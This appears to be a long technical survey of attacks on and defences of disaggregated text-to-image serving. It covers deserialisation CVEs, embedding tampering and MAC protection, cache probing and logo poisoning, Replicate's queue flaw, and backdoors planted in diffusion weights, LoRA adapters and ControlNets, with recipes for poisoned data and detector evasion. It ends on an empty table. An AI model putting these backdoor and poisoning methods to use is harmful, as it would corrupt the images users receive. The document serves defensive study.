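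No patch was available for CVE-2026-7301 when CERT/CC published its note on the vulnerability. The note also covers CVE-2026-7302, which let an attacker write a file anywhere the image server had permission to write. If that included the model directory, the attacker could replace the encoder's files without running any code.

In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another port that accepted pickle data without authentication. By then the developers had begun moving to msgpack, but pickle was still on by default. CERT/CC advised operators to turn pickle off and keep the service away from untrusted networks.

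### Embeddings supplied by users

vLLM's completions API, which generates text, can accept a prompt embedding in place of a written prompt. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes how a malformed embedding could crash the server and might let an attacker run code. The flaw affected versions 0.10.2 to 0.11.0.

vLLM already took two sensible precautions. According to OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), it opened the file with torch.load's restricted setting, and it checked that the result was a tensor with an accepted number type. The attack got past both because it used a sparse tensor, which saves space by listing only the entries that are not zero, each with its position.

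A sparse tensor can describe a table of 77 rows but list an entry in row 5,000. When the software expands the tensor into a full table, it reserves space for 77 rows and then writes the entry far beyond the end, which can overwrite other data in the server's memory. PyTorch can check the positions first, but from version 2.8.0 it left that check off by default.

The repair took several attempts. According to a later NVD entry, the first fix only turned the embedding feature off by default, so servers that enabled it remained exposed. Version 0.13.0 added the missing check. NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026) then described a way around a later version of the check. That version changed a setting for the whole process, so if two requests overlapped, one could restore the old setting while the other was still loading its tensor. Version 0.26.0 fixed this in August 2026.

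These flaws were in a language-model service, but an image service that accepts embeddings from customers or a remote encoder must load the same kind of data. For FLUX.2, the service could require a dense tensor of 512 by 15,360 numbers in the expected 16-bit format, with no infinite or undefined values. It should check the declared size before reserving memory. If it allows shorter prompts, the number of rows should match the number of tokens.

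Such checks stop malformed tensors but not the embedding of a different prompt, which has the right shape, type and range of values.

### Changing the numbers without running code

An attacker who can write to the channel between the encoder and the image generator can change a picture without running code on the server, which would expose everything the serving process can reach. The attacker can replace the prompt's embedding with that of another prompt, which anyone can compute if the service uses a public encoder.

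The two kinds of attack also leave different traces. Orca advises operators to watch for unexpected programs started by SGLang, new files in unusual places and connections to unknown addresses. An attacker who changes only the numbers in an embedding may cause none of these. The receiving software works as its developers intended, so patching a deserialisation flaw does not prevent this attack.

Zha and colleagues attached a hash, a short value computed from the data, to each tensor that DisagFusion transferred. The hashes matched at both ends, which ruled out accidental corruption. A plain hash does not protect against deliberate changes, because an attacker who can replace the tensor can also replace the hash with a matching one.

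Mutual authentication makes each side prove its identity with a secret before they exchange data. On ordinary network connections, an operator can use TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, with certificates for both the encoder and the generator. TLS also detects changes made to the data in transit. ZeroMQ's optional CURVE security mechanism offers similar protection.

Ordinary TLS does not cover direct transfers between GPUs, because they bypass the software that would encrypt the data. To protect these transfers, the operator has to restrict which processes can reach the shared memory. TLS protection also ends when the receiving program decrypts the message, so a proxy or queue that handles the embedding between the encoder and the generator can change its values and forward it over a second, valid TLS connection.

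### A message authentication code for each embedding

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. It protects the embedding itself, including while the embedding passes through a proxy or queue. HMAC-SHA256, a widely used method, produces a 256-bit tag from a message of any length.

Suppose the encoder and the image generator share a key K. For each request, the encoder computes

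t = HMAC(K, r ‖ m ‖ h ‖ E)

Here r is the request number, m is the encoder's version, h is a hash of the prompt, E is the embedding, and ‖ means concatenation. The encoder sends r, m, h, E and the tag t.

The generator recomputes the tag from the message it received and compares the result with the tag that was sent. It also has to compare r, m and h with the values it expects for the current job, because a valid tag proves only that someone with the key made this message for some request. It should get the expected values from the front end over a separate authenticated connection.

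For example, request 1041 is for "a bowl of soup" and request 1042 is for "a dog on the bench". An attacker on the connection wants the second customer to get a picture of soup. If the attacker copies the soup embedding into message 1042, E changes and the tag is no longer valid. If the attacker delivers the whole of message 1041 instead, the tag is valid, but the number should be 1042. Changing the number to 1042 makes the tag invalid again.

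| Interference | What the generator finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone shifts the embedding towards a gloomier mood | The tag does not match | Rejected |
| Someone delivers message 1041 for request 1042 | A valid tag with the wrong request number | Rejected |
| Someone resends yesterday's message for the same prompt | A valid tag with an old request number | Rejected |
| Someone changes the prompt on its way to the encoder | A valid tag with the wrong prompt hash | Rejected |
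| The scheduler sends the request to an outdated encoder | A valid tag with the wrong version | Rejected |
| An intruder controls the encoder and its key | A valid tag with all the expected values | Accepted |

The request number stops replays only if the service never reuses a number with the same key. If the counter reset to 1 after a restart, old messages would become valid for new requests with the same prompt and encoder version. Retries are a harmless exception, because resending the same embedding for the same request does not change what the generator draws. DisagFusion, for instance, uses request IDs to recognise retries.

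The prompt hash must cover the text that the encoder should receive. If the service rewrites prompts, the front end has to hash the rewritten version, or the generator will reject legitimate requests. The tag then cannot reveal changes that a reseller or the rewriter made before the front end computed the hash.

The pieces joined to compute the tag also need fixed lengths or clear separators. If the software only joined digits, request 1 with version 12 and request 11 with version 2 would both produce "112", and with the same prompt hash and embedding, the tag for one would also be valid for the other. The tag should cover everything the encoder sends, including any pooled vector and the embedding of the empty text used for guidance, because an attacker could change anything left out without invalidating the tag.

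The generator should check the tag on the raw bytes before it rebuilds the tensor, so that a message from someone without the key never reaches the code that contained the flaws in SGLang and vLLM. The generator must then use the copy it checked rather than fetch the data again, because an intruder could change the data in between.

Computing and checking the tag takes little time. A processor that hashes one gigabyte per second needs about 16 milliseconds at each end for a 15.7 MB FLUX.2 embedding, which adds up to 1.6% of a two-second job and less of a longer one. In a system such as LegoDiffusion, the operator would also have to copy the embedding out of GPU memory or compute the tag on the GPU. Yang and colleagues avoid such copying because a single SDXL request with a ControlNet moves 5.3 GiB between models, but the embedding is a tiny part of that.

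Protecting the key is harder. TensorRT-LLM creates one when the server starts and passes it to the participating machines in an environment variable, a setting that programs on each machine can read. Code running inside the serving process can therefore read the key. On a platform that runs customers' own model code, the operator would need to keep the key in a separate process that the customers' code cannot access.

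If all encoders share one key, an intruder in any of them can forge messages from the rest. Giving each encoder its own key limits the damage to the compromised encoder. Digital signatures are better for a remote encoder with many users, because the encoder signs with a private key and each user checks the signature with a public key that cannot create signatures.

These checks do not help when the encoder is compromised. In the example, an intruder in the encoder receives "a dog on the bench" with the correct request number and computes the correct prompt hash. The intruder then encodes "a bowl of soup" and uses the key to tag the soup embedding as the answer to request 1042. Every comparison succeeds because a MAC proves who produced the message and that no one changed it afterwards, but does not prove that the embedding belongs to the prompt. An encoder with a backdoor in its weights produces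 the same result without an intruder, since the service's own software tags the false embedding. To rule out a replaced encoder file, the operator needs separate evidence of which encoder is running, such as attestation.

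## Caches and queues shared between customers

A customer who can only type prompts may be able to change other customers' images if the service saves work from one request and reuses it in another. A customer who can upload a model may get as far as the queue where everyone's requests wait for a GPU. Researchers have demonstrated the first attack on a copy of a published system and the second on a commercial platform.

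### Starting from someone else's unfinished picture

*Approximate Caching for Efficiently Serving Diffusion Models* (Agarwal, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes NIRVANA, a system from Adobe Research that keeps partly finished generations in an "approximate cache" and reuses them when a new prompt resembles an old one.

NIRVANA uses CLIP to turn each new prompt into a single vector of 768 numbers, then finds the stored prompt with the highest cosine similarity. If the similarity is too low, the request is a miss, and the service generates the picture from pure noise in 50 steps, saving the prompt's vector and the latents after steps 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. If the similarity is high enough, the request is a hit, and the service loads one of the latents saved for the stored prompt and runs only the remaining steps.

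A similarity above about 0.65 counts as a cache hit, and closer prompts let the service skip more steps. Skipping K of N steps saves K/N of the image generator's work. In a 50-step run, resuming after step 10 saves 20% and resuming after step 25 saves half.

The remaining steps use the correct embedding for the new prompt. Only the starting latent comes from another customer's request, but the early steps that produced it determine much of the picture. Agarwal and colleagues found that the generator fixes the layout within the first 20% of the steps and the colours within the first 40%. After about half the steps, a new prompt had hardly any effect. They could turn a brown horse into a white one from a latent saved after 10 steps, but not from one saved after 15.

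In tests with real users' prompts, 88% of requests were cache hits and GPU work fell by 21%. The saving is much smaller because most hits skip only a few steps. The pictures remained good. In a study with 60 participants, 79% liked NIRVANA's pictures and 86% liked those generated from scratch. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the method would be less useful for models that need few steps. For instance, the FLUX.2 variant that takes 4 steps has few to skip.

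### Recovering other customers' prompts

In *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Sun, Jie and Liu (2025) built their own copy of NIRVANA on rented cloud GPUs and attacked it as ordinary customers. They did not attack any live product, and they informed NIRVANA's developers of the risks. They presented the work at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026.

The main attack, CachePollution, plants a cache entry that puts a logo into other customers' images. Customers will hit the entry only if their prompts resemble it, so the attacker first uses a companion attack, CacheTransparency, to recover prompts already in the cache.

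Response times and image layouts can both give clues about the cache. Cache hits are faster than misses because they skip some denoising steps. On an H100 GPU, skipping a tenth of the steps made FLUX 0.92 seconds faster, a difference measurable from over 600 km away. Images that start from the same cached entry also tend to share a layout.

CacheTransparency has four stages:

1. The attacker combines a subject with randomly chosen style words, sends many such prompts and keeps those that come back quickly.
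2. A small network compares the prompts and the layouts of the pictures, and groups the hits that seem to come from the same entry.
3. For each group, an optimiser looks for the vector of the unknown prompt.
4. A small language model, GPT-2, turns that vector into text.

The third stage resembles finding a place on a map from its distances to several known towns. The response time shows roughly how many steps the service skipped, and therefore how similar each probe pᵢ is to the hidden prompt. If sᵢ is that estimated similarity, the optimiser adjusts a vector E to minimise

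(1/n) · Σ (cos(E, pᵢ) − sᵢ)²

The recovered prompts had an average similarity of 0.75 to 0.81 to the originals, depending on the model and the prompt collection. The wording differed a good deal, with a word-overlap score of only 0.20 to 0.25 out of 1. The recovered prompts are still close enough for CachePollution, because the cache compares vectors rather than words.

Recovering one prompt took a median of 4,385 probes. At 9.8 seconds per full FLUX picture, sending them one at a time would take about 12 hours. One round of probing can recover several prompts, and when a round recovered 11, the median fell to 874 probes per prompt.

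A live cache might be harder to probe. Sun and colleagues kept the cache's contents fixed during this test, whereas NIRVANA adds an entry after every miss. An attacker's failed probes would therefore enter the cache, and later probes could hit them instead of other customers' prompts.

### Planting a logo

To plant a logo, the attacker needs a prompt that describes it but stays close to the recovered prompt. Sun and colleagues trained a small network to combine the two, and an optimiser then adjusts the result to minimise

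(1 − S_prompt)² + (1 − S_logo)²

S_prompt is the new vector's similarity to the recovered prompt, and S_logo is its similarity to the logo description. Values of 0.9 and 0.7, for example, give 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Another model turns the vector into text, which the attacker submits like any other prompt.

The service stores a prompt only after a cache miss, and the attacker's prompt is likely to hit the entry it imitates. The attacker therefore has to resubmit it from time to time until the service deletes the original entry. A slow response then shows that the prompt missed and the service stored the planted version. The attack worked better on small caches because they delete entries sooner. It also worked better when the cache deleted the oldest entries first than under NIRVANA's own rule, which keeps the entries that have saved the most computation.

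The test used four well-known logos, including those of Nike and McDonald's, and two invented ones. The team used 50 recovered prompts for each logo to make 300 planted prompts in total. They then replayed a million prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of real users' requests, in their original order. They used DINOv2, a vision model, to check for the logo in each picture that came from a planted entry. As a baseline, they inserted the logo's description at a random place in the recovered prompts.

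| Image model | Method | Requests that hit a planted entry | Pictures with a logo | Share of hits with a logo | Share of all requests with a logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | Random insertion | 2,624 | 1,580 | 60% | 0.16% |
| FLUX | CachePollution | 3,646 | 2,104 | 58% | 0.21% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Random insertion | 3,408 | 883 | 26% | 0.09% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CachePollution | 4,931 | 1,360 | 28% | 0.14% |

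On FLUX, about one request in 274 hit a planted cache entry, and one in 475 produced a logo. On average, each planted prompt affected 12 requests and put a logo in 7 pictures. The optimised wording got 39% more hits than random insertion, but the requests that hit were no more likely to produce a logo. Most of the logos did not appear in Stable Diffusion 3's pictures because the version tested often fails to draw a logo even when the prompt asks for one.

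These rates may be too high. The paper gives totals for all six logos, and if the team replayed the million prompts separately for each logo, the shares of all requests would be a sixth of those in the table. The paper also does not report how often DINOv2 detects a logo in pictures from an unpoisoned cache.

The attack also takes a lot of work for what it achieves. Recovering 50 prompts would take roughly 44,000 to 219,000 probes, or between 21 and 104 generated pictures for every logo that reached a FLUX user. An attacker might avoid this probing by copying prompts from a public gallery, but Sun and colleagues did not test this. In another experiment, where two customers exchanged secret messages through the cache, planted entries lasted up to 44 hours.

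### Protecting a shared cache

Giving each customer a separate cache stops both attacks, because no one can hit or probe another customer's entries. *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, a 2026 study of caches for language models, proposes doing this by adding a user identifier to the cache key, the label under which a cache stores each entry. The study warns that this lowers the hit rate and raises cost and delay.

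Giving each customer a separate cache would increase NIRVANA's GPU work by at most 27%. If the separate caches never produced a hit, GPU work would rise from 79% to 100% of the amount needed without caching. The real increase should be smaller because people often repeat or slightly alter their own prompts within a session.

Tests of a variant of NIRVANA at different cache sizes give a rough idea of what a small cache can do. With room for 1,500 latents, from about 300 prompts, it had a hit rate of 65% and saved 12% of GPU work, compared with 93% and 23% with room for 1.5 million. But the small cache held latents from all users' recent prompts, while a new customer's own cache would start empty. Agarwal and colleagues also found strong similarities between different users' prompts, which separate caches could not use.

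The operator also has to decide who counts as a customer. If a reseller sends all its users' prompts through one account, a cache for that account still lets those users affect one another.

*CacheSolidarity* (2026) lets customers of a language model share cached computation until the overlap between their prompts looks suspicious, then isolates the entries concerned. This limits what an attacker can learn from response times, but it does not address content that an attacker plants in the cache. It also relies on prompts that begin with exactly the same text, whereas an approximate cache accepts prompts that are only similar.

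Sun and colleagues suggest three other defences but did not measure any of them. The first is to choose at random among several suitable entries instead of always taking the closest. If there were four clean entries to choose from alongside each planted one, the number of logos on FLUX would fall from 2,104 to about 420. The service would skip fewer steps on average, because it would often start from an entry whose prompt is less similar. Random choice gives no protection when the planted entry is the only suitable one.

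The second defense is a filter that looks for logos in prompts and images. An operator could apply it only when deciding what to cache, so a customer who asks for a logo would still get one, but nothing from that request would be stored. Apart from the time needed to run the filter and the loss of those cache entries, this would slow the service little. It would not stop an attacker who planted something other than a logo, such as a political symbol or a gloomier mood.

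The third option is to slow down or block customers who send unusually many prompts. At a limit of 200 pictures a day, 4,385 probes would take 22 days. An attacker could spread the work over several accounts, and a low limit would inconvenience professional users. The operator could also delay cache hits until they take as long as misses, which would keep the saving in GPU work but lose the faster response. This delay would make probing harder but not impossible, since Sun and colleagues note that an attacker can identify hits from the pictures alone by making many more comparisons.

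Skipping fewer steps would also help. Sun and colleagues found that logos often fail to appear when a request reuses only the first few steps, because the user's own prompt then guides most of the generation. The operator would lose the cache hits that save the most computation, but these are rare. In NIRVANA, only 8% of requests skipped half the steps.

*LaCache* (2026) adds a second check to language-model caches. Before returning a stored answer, it compares the answer's first few words with those the model would give to the new question. Each earlier defence it tested failed against at least one kind of attack. An image has no opening words to compare, so the nearest equivalent is to check whether the finished image matches the prompt.

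### Stored encoder outputs

Some serving software also caches encoder output. vLLM-Omni can store prompt embeddings so that a repeated prompt skips the text encoder. *Integrating the Diffusion Prompt-Embedding Cache* (2026), a guide for developers who train image models with verl-omni, explains that the feature is off by default and that each worker process has its own cache. The default size is 32 entries.

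vLLM's embedding cache is much harder to poison than NIRVANA's because it requires an exact match. According to the source code, the key combines the pipeline's name with every setting passed to the encoding function, including the prompt, so a customer who submits a similar prompt gets a separate entry. Customers who submit the same prompt with the same settings share an entry, but they would have received the same embedding anyway.

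The cache key does not include the encoder's weights. If an operator replaced the encoder in a running process, or added a LoRA adapter to it, without clearing the cache, repeated prompts would still get the old encoder's embeddings. An operator who had removed a backdoored encoder could therefore keep serving its embeddings for those prompts.

The cache also returns the stored embedding table X itself, not a copy. Suppose an intruder's code adds a direction d to X in place. The first customer gets X + d, and the cache now holds X + d too. If the code runs again when a second customer sends the same prompt, that customer gets X + 2d. Even if the operator removes the code, the altered entry stays until the cache drops it. Copying the table on every hit prevents this and takes little time for a table of a few megabytes.

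vLLM-Omni's *Encoder Embedding Data Sharing for Disaggregated Omni-Modality Inference* (2026) proposes a cache shared by several machines for encoders that process pictures, sound and video. It warns that the cache can return the wrong embedding without an error if the key leaves out any setting that affects the encoder's output. The proposed key includes the model's version and the image size, but no customer identifier. Anyone able to write to such a cache could put a false embedding under a valid key, and every machine that fetched it would use it.

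vLLM has already had a faulty key in its software for models that take pictures as input. OSV's *vLLM has a Weakness in MultiModalHasher Image Hashing Implementation* describes how the software computed the key from a picture's pixels but not its dimensions. A picture of 30 by 100 pixels and another of 100 by 30 could therefore share an entry if their pixels came in the same order. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* warns that an attacker could use this to poison the cache. OSV rates the flaw 4.2 out of 10.

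Keys that customers choose themselves carry a similar risk. According to its documentation, vLLM lets a caller give a picture an identifier and later send only the identifier. In a discussion on GitHub (2025), a developer acknowledged that two users using the same identifier could get incorrect results. If customers share the cache, someone who guessed the identifier of another customer's picture might also be able to ask questions about it without having seen it. Adding the customer's account to the key would prevent both problems.

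How much speed a cache adds depends on how often inputs repeat. NVIDIA's *Qwen3-VL Embedding Cache A/B* reports 16.4% more output when 800 of 1,000 requests reused a picture. According to verl-omni, the gain for text-to-image services can be small when prompts are unique or image generation takes most of the time. Operators of these services therefore lose little speed by keeping each customer's cache separate or turning caching off.

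### The shared queue at Replicate

Replicate is a platform where customers upload AI models and run them on its GPUs. Each model runs in a container, which isolates its software from other containers on the same machine. In January 2024 the security company Wiz told Replicate that a malicious model could reach other customers' requests.

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how the company's researchers uploaded a model to Replicate and used it to run commands inside the model's container. They could not easily break out of the container, but it shared a network with a trusted Replicate program that passed jobs to the model. That program had an open, unencrypted connection to a central database that held a queue of requests from several customers. The researchers did not know the database's password, so they injected their own commands into the connection after the program had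 logged in.

Each item in the queue contained the user's input and an address to notify about the result. The researchers took out an item, replaced the address with their own server's, and put the item back. Their server received the input and then the output, and they showed that it could alter the output.

The item belonged to a second account that Wiz controlled, so the test did not expose anyone else's data. Wiz did not report changing an input, but an attacker who can rewrite an item's address could presumably rewrite its prompt too. An image model would then generate the wrong picture even though it was working correctly.

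Replicate staff members nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke write in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* that they knew the internal traffic needed encryption but had expected container isolation to give them time. On 2 February 2024, less than a day after Wiz recommended doing so, they removed the network privileges that the attack needed. Since 20 February they have also encrypted all internal traffic from the model containers. They found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and Wiz reported that no customer data had been compromised.

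Wiz later reached the same database again, this time through a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025, *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*). A specially made container could open the host machine's files, and the researchers found the database password among the files on Replicate's host. Authenticated, encrypted connections offer little protection against someone who has the password. NVIDIA fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-0132, in version 1.16.2.

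Ben-Sasson and Riancho conclude that operators should not rely on containers as the only barrier between customers. They recommend virtual machines, which give each customer a separate operating system, or hardened containers such as gVisor. Operators can also give each machine a password that gives access only to the jobs assigned to that machine, so an intruder who escapes from one container cannot read or change the whole queue.

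## Interference after the encoder

A user can get the wrong picture even if the operator runs the genuine encoder, protects the embedding on its way to the image generator and isolates customers from one another. The generator's weights and adapters, the starting noise, the decoder, the safety filter and the file store all affect the result after encoding.

### Image generator weights

Someone who supplies or replaces the generator's weights can change what it draws from a correct embedding. An unaltered encoder converts a trigger in the prompt into its usual vectors, but the altered generator has been trained to draw something else when it receives them.

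A clean encoder should stop a generator backdoor that depends on a tampered encoder to activate it. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes such an attack. The tampered encoder converts the trigger into a special embedding, and the tampered generator draws the attacker's picture only when it receives that embedding.

### Backdooring Bias: 400 poisoned pictures

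An attacker who cannot change the weights directly may still be able to insert pictures into a developer's fine-tuning data. *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of ordinary words, such as "president" and "writing", as triggers, so customers may activate the backdoor by accident. When a prompt contains both words, the model still produces a picture of a president writing but adds details that the customer didn't request, such as a bald head and a red tie.

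An earlier version of the paper, *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (2024), describes how the attacker prepares the training data. The attacker uses GPT-4 to write prompts that contain both trigger words and the unwanted detail, turns them into pictures with Midjourney, and then deletes the detail from the captions. For example, a picture of a bald president in a red tie gets a caption that mentions only a president writing. A model trained on 400 such pairs learns to add the missing detail. The training data also includes 400 normal pictures for each trigger word on its own, which teach the model to add the detail only when both words appear.

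The attacker also discards any pair whose CLIP similarity is below 0.3, because developers often use that threshold to remove mismatched captions. The poisoned pictures cost $10 to $15, not counting the fine-tuning.

Naseh and his co-authors fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL but do not say whether they also trained the text encoder. Fine-tuning usually leaves the encoder frozen. If theirs did, the backdoor is entirely in the generator, and a correct embedding offers no protection.

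The reported average success rate of about 93% comes from tests with one fixed prompt per attack and 1,000 pictures per prompt. A more realistic test used 300 varied prompts per attack and 20 pictures per prompt.

| Trigger words | Added detail | Poisoned model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor, reading | Dark skin | 80.8% | 18.2% |
| Chinese, eating | Old age | 68.8% | 43.9% |
| professor, cinematic | A woman | 68.5% | 8.6% |
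| president, writing | Bald head and red tie | 64.6% | 12.0% |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 50.2% | 13.5% |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 47.4% | 6.9% |

The average here is 63%, compared with 17% for the clean models. LLaVA classified the pictures by answering questions such as "Does the person look old?" On 500 pictures, its answers matched human judgments 97.6% of the time for skin colour and 90.4% for top hats. The team did not report the same check for age, gender or baldness.

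The two-word trigger has some effect even when only "professor" is present. The poisoned model then produced a woman in 59.7% of pictures, compared with 14.7% for the clean model, so an operator might notice the change without knowing the second word.

Accidental activation may also be rare. The first version of *Injecting Bias in Text-To-Image Models via Composite-Trigger Backdoors* (2024) reports that a search of about 7 million Midjourney prompts found each pair of trigger words between zero and eight times. These counts look too low. "Cinematic" appeared in 14% of all prompts and "professor" in 2,399, so about 335 prompts should have contained both by chance, but the reported count is zero. Even 335 would be only one prompt in 22,000. An attacker who wants frequent activations needs more common trigger words, or a prompt tool that inserts the triggers.

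The backdoor persisted when the team mixed the 400 poisoned pictures into a training set of 200,000, with a bias rate still well above the clean model's. Further training on up to 50,000 clean pictures reduced the bias but did not remove it. Poisoned data can also work without a trigger. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) used such data to make models add logos to pictures without any mention of logos in the prompt.

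Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, built 17 models with two-word backdoors and tested a defence on them. A vision model examined ten pictures at a time for recurring details that the prompts hadn't requested, and found the planted detail in 91.6% of tests. Further training then reduced the average share of pictures with the planted detail from 86–90% to 12–20%, depending on which of three models judged them.

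The detection test was easier than an operator's task because people had already selected pictures that showed the planted detail. The removal figures are also uncertain because the judges sometimes disagreed widely. When Cai and colleagues used Unified Concept Editing to remove a gender bias, the three judges put the remaining bias at 55%, 0% and 95%.

### BadBlocks: changing under 2% of the weights

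The generators in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 are U-Nets, networks that shrink the unfinished picture and then enlarge it. In *BadBlocks*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor by training only selected layers in the enlarging half and freezing everything else. They compared the computing resources this required with those of three earlier attacks, using 20,000 training samples on an NVIDIA A40 GPU. BadT2I, from *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023), trains the whole generator, Rickrolling trains the encoder, and VillanDiffusion trains both.

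| Attack | Weights trained, of 1,066 million | GPU memory | Time for one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 859 million | 18.5 GB | 7.5 hours |
| VillanDiffusion | 1,066 million | 21.4 GB | 9.5 hours |
| Rickrolling | 123 million | 7.0 GB | 3.2 hours |
| BadBlocks | 18 million | 5.6 GB | 1.4 hours |

The main experiments used five passes, or about seven hours at that speed. The attack success rate was 99.95% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 99.82% on version 2.1 and 99.97% on Realistic Vision 4.0. Wu and colleagues measured success by how closely each image resembled the attacker's target picture, so these figures do not show that the method can change one detail while leaving the rest of the image intact. On clean prompts, image quality fell slightly on version 1.5 (FID rose from 17.98 to 18.78) and improved slightly on the other two models.

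The table makes encoder attacks look more compute-intensive than they need to be, since the fastest take under two minutes. BadBlocks uses little compute for an attack on the generator, but no less than the fastest encoder attacks.

The clearer advantage of BadBlocks is that it is harder to detect. One type of detector averages the cross-attention maps from all the generator's blocks and looks for the unusually uniform patterns that many triggers cause. BadBlocks alters so few blocks that averaging them with the normal ones hides the pattern. For the same five triggers, the detector caught 94% to 97% of Rickrolling samples but 9% to 11% of BadBlocks samples. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025) describes a detector that instead measures how each word of the prompt changes activity inside the network. It works on both U-Nets and the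 newer transformer generators.

The layers altered by BadBlocks drew detailed targets poorly when less than 10% of the training data was poisoned, so the method suits someone who controls the whole training run. Backdooring Bias also works for someone who can only contribute pictures. Wu and colleagues tested BadBlocks only on U-Nets. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use transformers, which have no enlarging half, so an attacker would first have to find out which of their layers to train. Future attacks may need even less computation, since *STEDiff* reports that only a few of the denoising steps matter for planting a backdoor.

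### Adapters as a second path for weights

A LoRA adapter lets an attacker change the generator without replacing its main file. Adapter files are usually between 2 and 200 MB, and people exchange them freely. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who copies a popular paid adapter, adds hidden behaviour and offers the result for free. One version links everyday words to propaganda or advertising. Another produces forbidden pictures when someone enters a secret key.

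The poisoned adapters succeeded in nearly 100% of tests on the sharing sites Civitai and Liblib, and neither site detected them. The adapters still worked after users switched to a different base model or merged them with other adapters more than five times. A customer who publishes a merged adapter can therefore spread the backdoor without knowing it. According to Chen and colleagues, the sites check preview images and text but have no tools for finding malicious behaviour in the weights.

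Training a hidden function into such a small file takes some care. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, wanted "car" to produce a car and "cool car" to produce a cat. Ordinary training on poisoned pictures succeeded only 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the two phrases have similar embeddings and the training signals conflict. The team added a loss that moves the trigger's embedding towards the target and away from the ordinary meaning:

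L = (1 − s_target)² + (1 + s_ordinary)²

s_target and s_ordinary are the trigger's cosine similarities to "cat" and "car". If they start at 0.2 and 0.9, the loss is 0.64 + 3.61 = 4.25. If they then move to 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 0.01 + 1.21 = 1.22. With this addition, the success rate rose to 99.8%.

This adapter changes both the encoder and the generator. An operator who refused its encoder weights would keep the embedding correct, which would probably make the attack much weaker. Refusing encoder weights would have no effect on an adapter that changes only the generator.

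Adapters are especially hard to control in a system such as LegoDiffusion, which can patch them into the generator while it is producing an image. The software starts downloading an adapter when the request arrives and checks after each denoising step whether the download has finished. Verifying the generator at startup therefore does not cover the adapter or the patched weights. An attacker could replace the file in remote storage, redirect the download or supply a poisoned adapter.

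Customers who use different adapters can share one copy of the generator. Yang and colleagues explain that the system swaps one patch for another between requests. A faulty swap could therefore affect the next customer. Suppose the software removes a patch by rereading the adapter file and subtracting its values. An adapter that adds 0.10 raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.60. If someone replaces the file before removal so that the software subtracts only 0.04, the weight ends up at 0.56 instead of 0.50. Restoring the original weights from a verified copy avoids this problem.

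The operator should also check each adapter's signature or hash after downloading it and patch the model with exactly the bytes it checked. This blocks substituted files but not an approved adapter that contained a backdoor from the start.

ControlNet gives an attacker another input to use as a trigger, the reference picture. In *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025), the attacker trains a ControlNet to recognise a mark in that picture. When the mark is present, the ControlNet feeds the generator signals that steer every step towards the attacker's image. The prompt, the embedding and the generator's weights are unchanged. The attacker has to supply the ControlNet file and get the mark into a reference picture. One popular file could affect many customers, since Yang and colleagues report that the top five ControlNets serve 95% of generation requests on Alibaba's platform.

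### Starting noise and guidance settings

The software normally creates the starting noise from a number called a seed. Someone with write access to the running process can choose the seed, or replace the noise with a mixture that already contains another picture. The formula used in training shows how. At a step where a_t is 0.25, the mixture is

x_t = 0.5 · x₀ + 0.87 · ε

where x₀ is the attacker's picture in latent form. If generation starts from that step, the layout of x₀ can survive under a correct prompt, much as half-finished images from a shared cache can. The attacker doesn't need to train anything.

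A trigger can also be in the noise. Wu and colleagues describe two earlier attacks, TrojDiff and BadDiffusion, that train a generator to produce a chosen result when the noise contains a particular pattern. The attacker needs both a modified generator and control of the noise.

The guidance weight determines how strongly the prompt affects each step. Suppose that for one value in the latent, the network predicts 0.6 with the prompt and 0.2 without it. At a weight of 4, the result is 0.2 + 4 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 1.8. At a weight of 0, the result is 0.2, so the prompt has no effect even if its embedding is accurate. At −1, the result is −0.2, which pushes the picture away from what the user asked for. An intruder who can edit a configuration file could make either change. An unusual weight is easy to spot in a log, so a careful attacker might lower it only slightly, making the service follow prompts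 less closely.

To save time, some systems compute the predictions with and without the prompt on separate GPUs and combine them after every step. An attacker who can alter either result in transit can steer the picture without changing the embedding or the guidance weight.

### Decoder, safety filter and stored picture

Even if the text embedding is correct, someone who replaces the decoder can tint every picture, blur faces, add a mark in one corner or output a different image. Limiting the change to certain requests is harder, because the decoder never receives the prompt and would have to recognise those requests from the latent. In LegoDiffusion's example workflow, the autoencoder that decodes the image also converts the user's reference picture into a latent, so a tampered version could also distort that picture before generation starts.

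Whoever controls the safety filter decides which generated images users receive. Raising its threshold lets forbidden images through, and adding a rule could block every image of a particular politician. An attacker may need only access to the filter's settings to make these changes. Disabling the filter also makes other attacks more useful, such as an adapter that produces forbidden images in response to a secret key.

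After the filter has approved a picture, the service stores it and sends the user a link or a file. Anyone who can write to that storage can edit or replace the picture. Wiz's researchers showed on Replicate that an intruder with access to the request queue could alter a model's output without modifying the model. If the service attaches a signed C2PA record when it creates the picture, later edits invalidate the signature. An attacker could still remove the record, or substitute another genuine picture that has its own valid record. Detecting a substitution requires a record that identifies the request as well as the file.

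### Comparing the encoder with later components

| Component | Effort | Precision of control | Visibility | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
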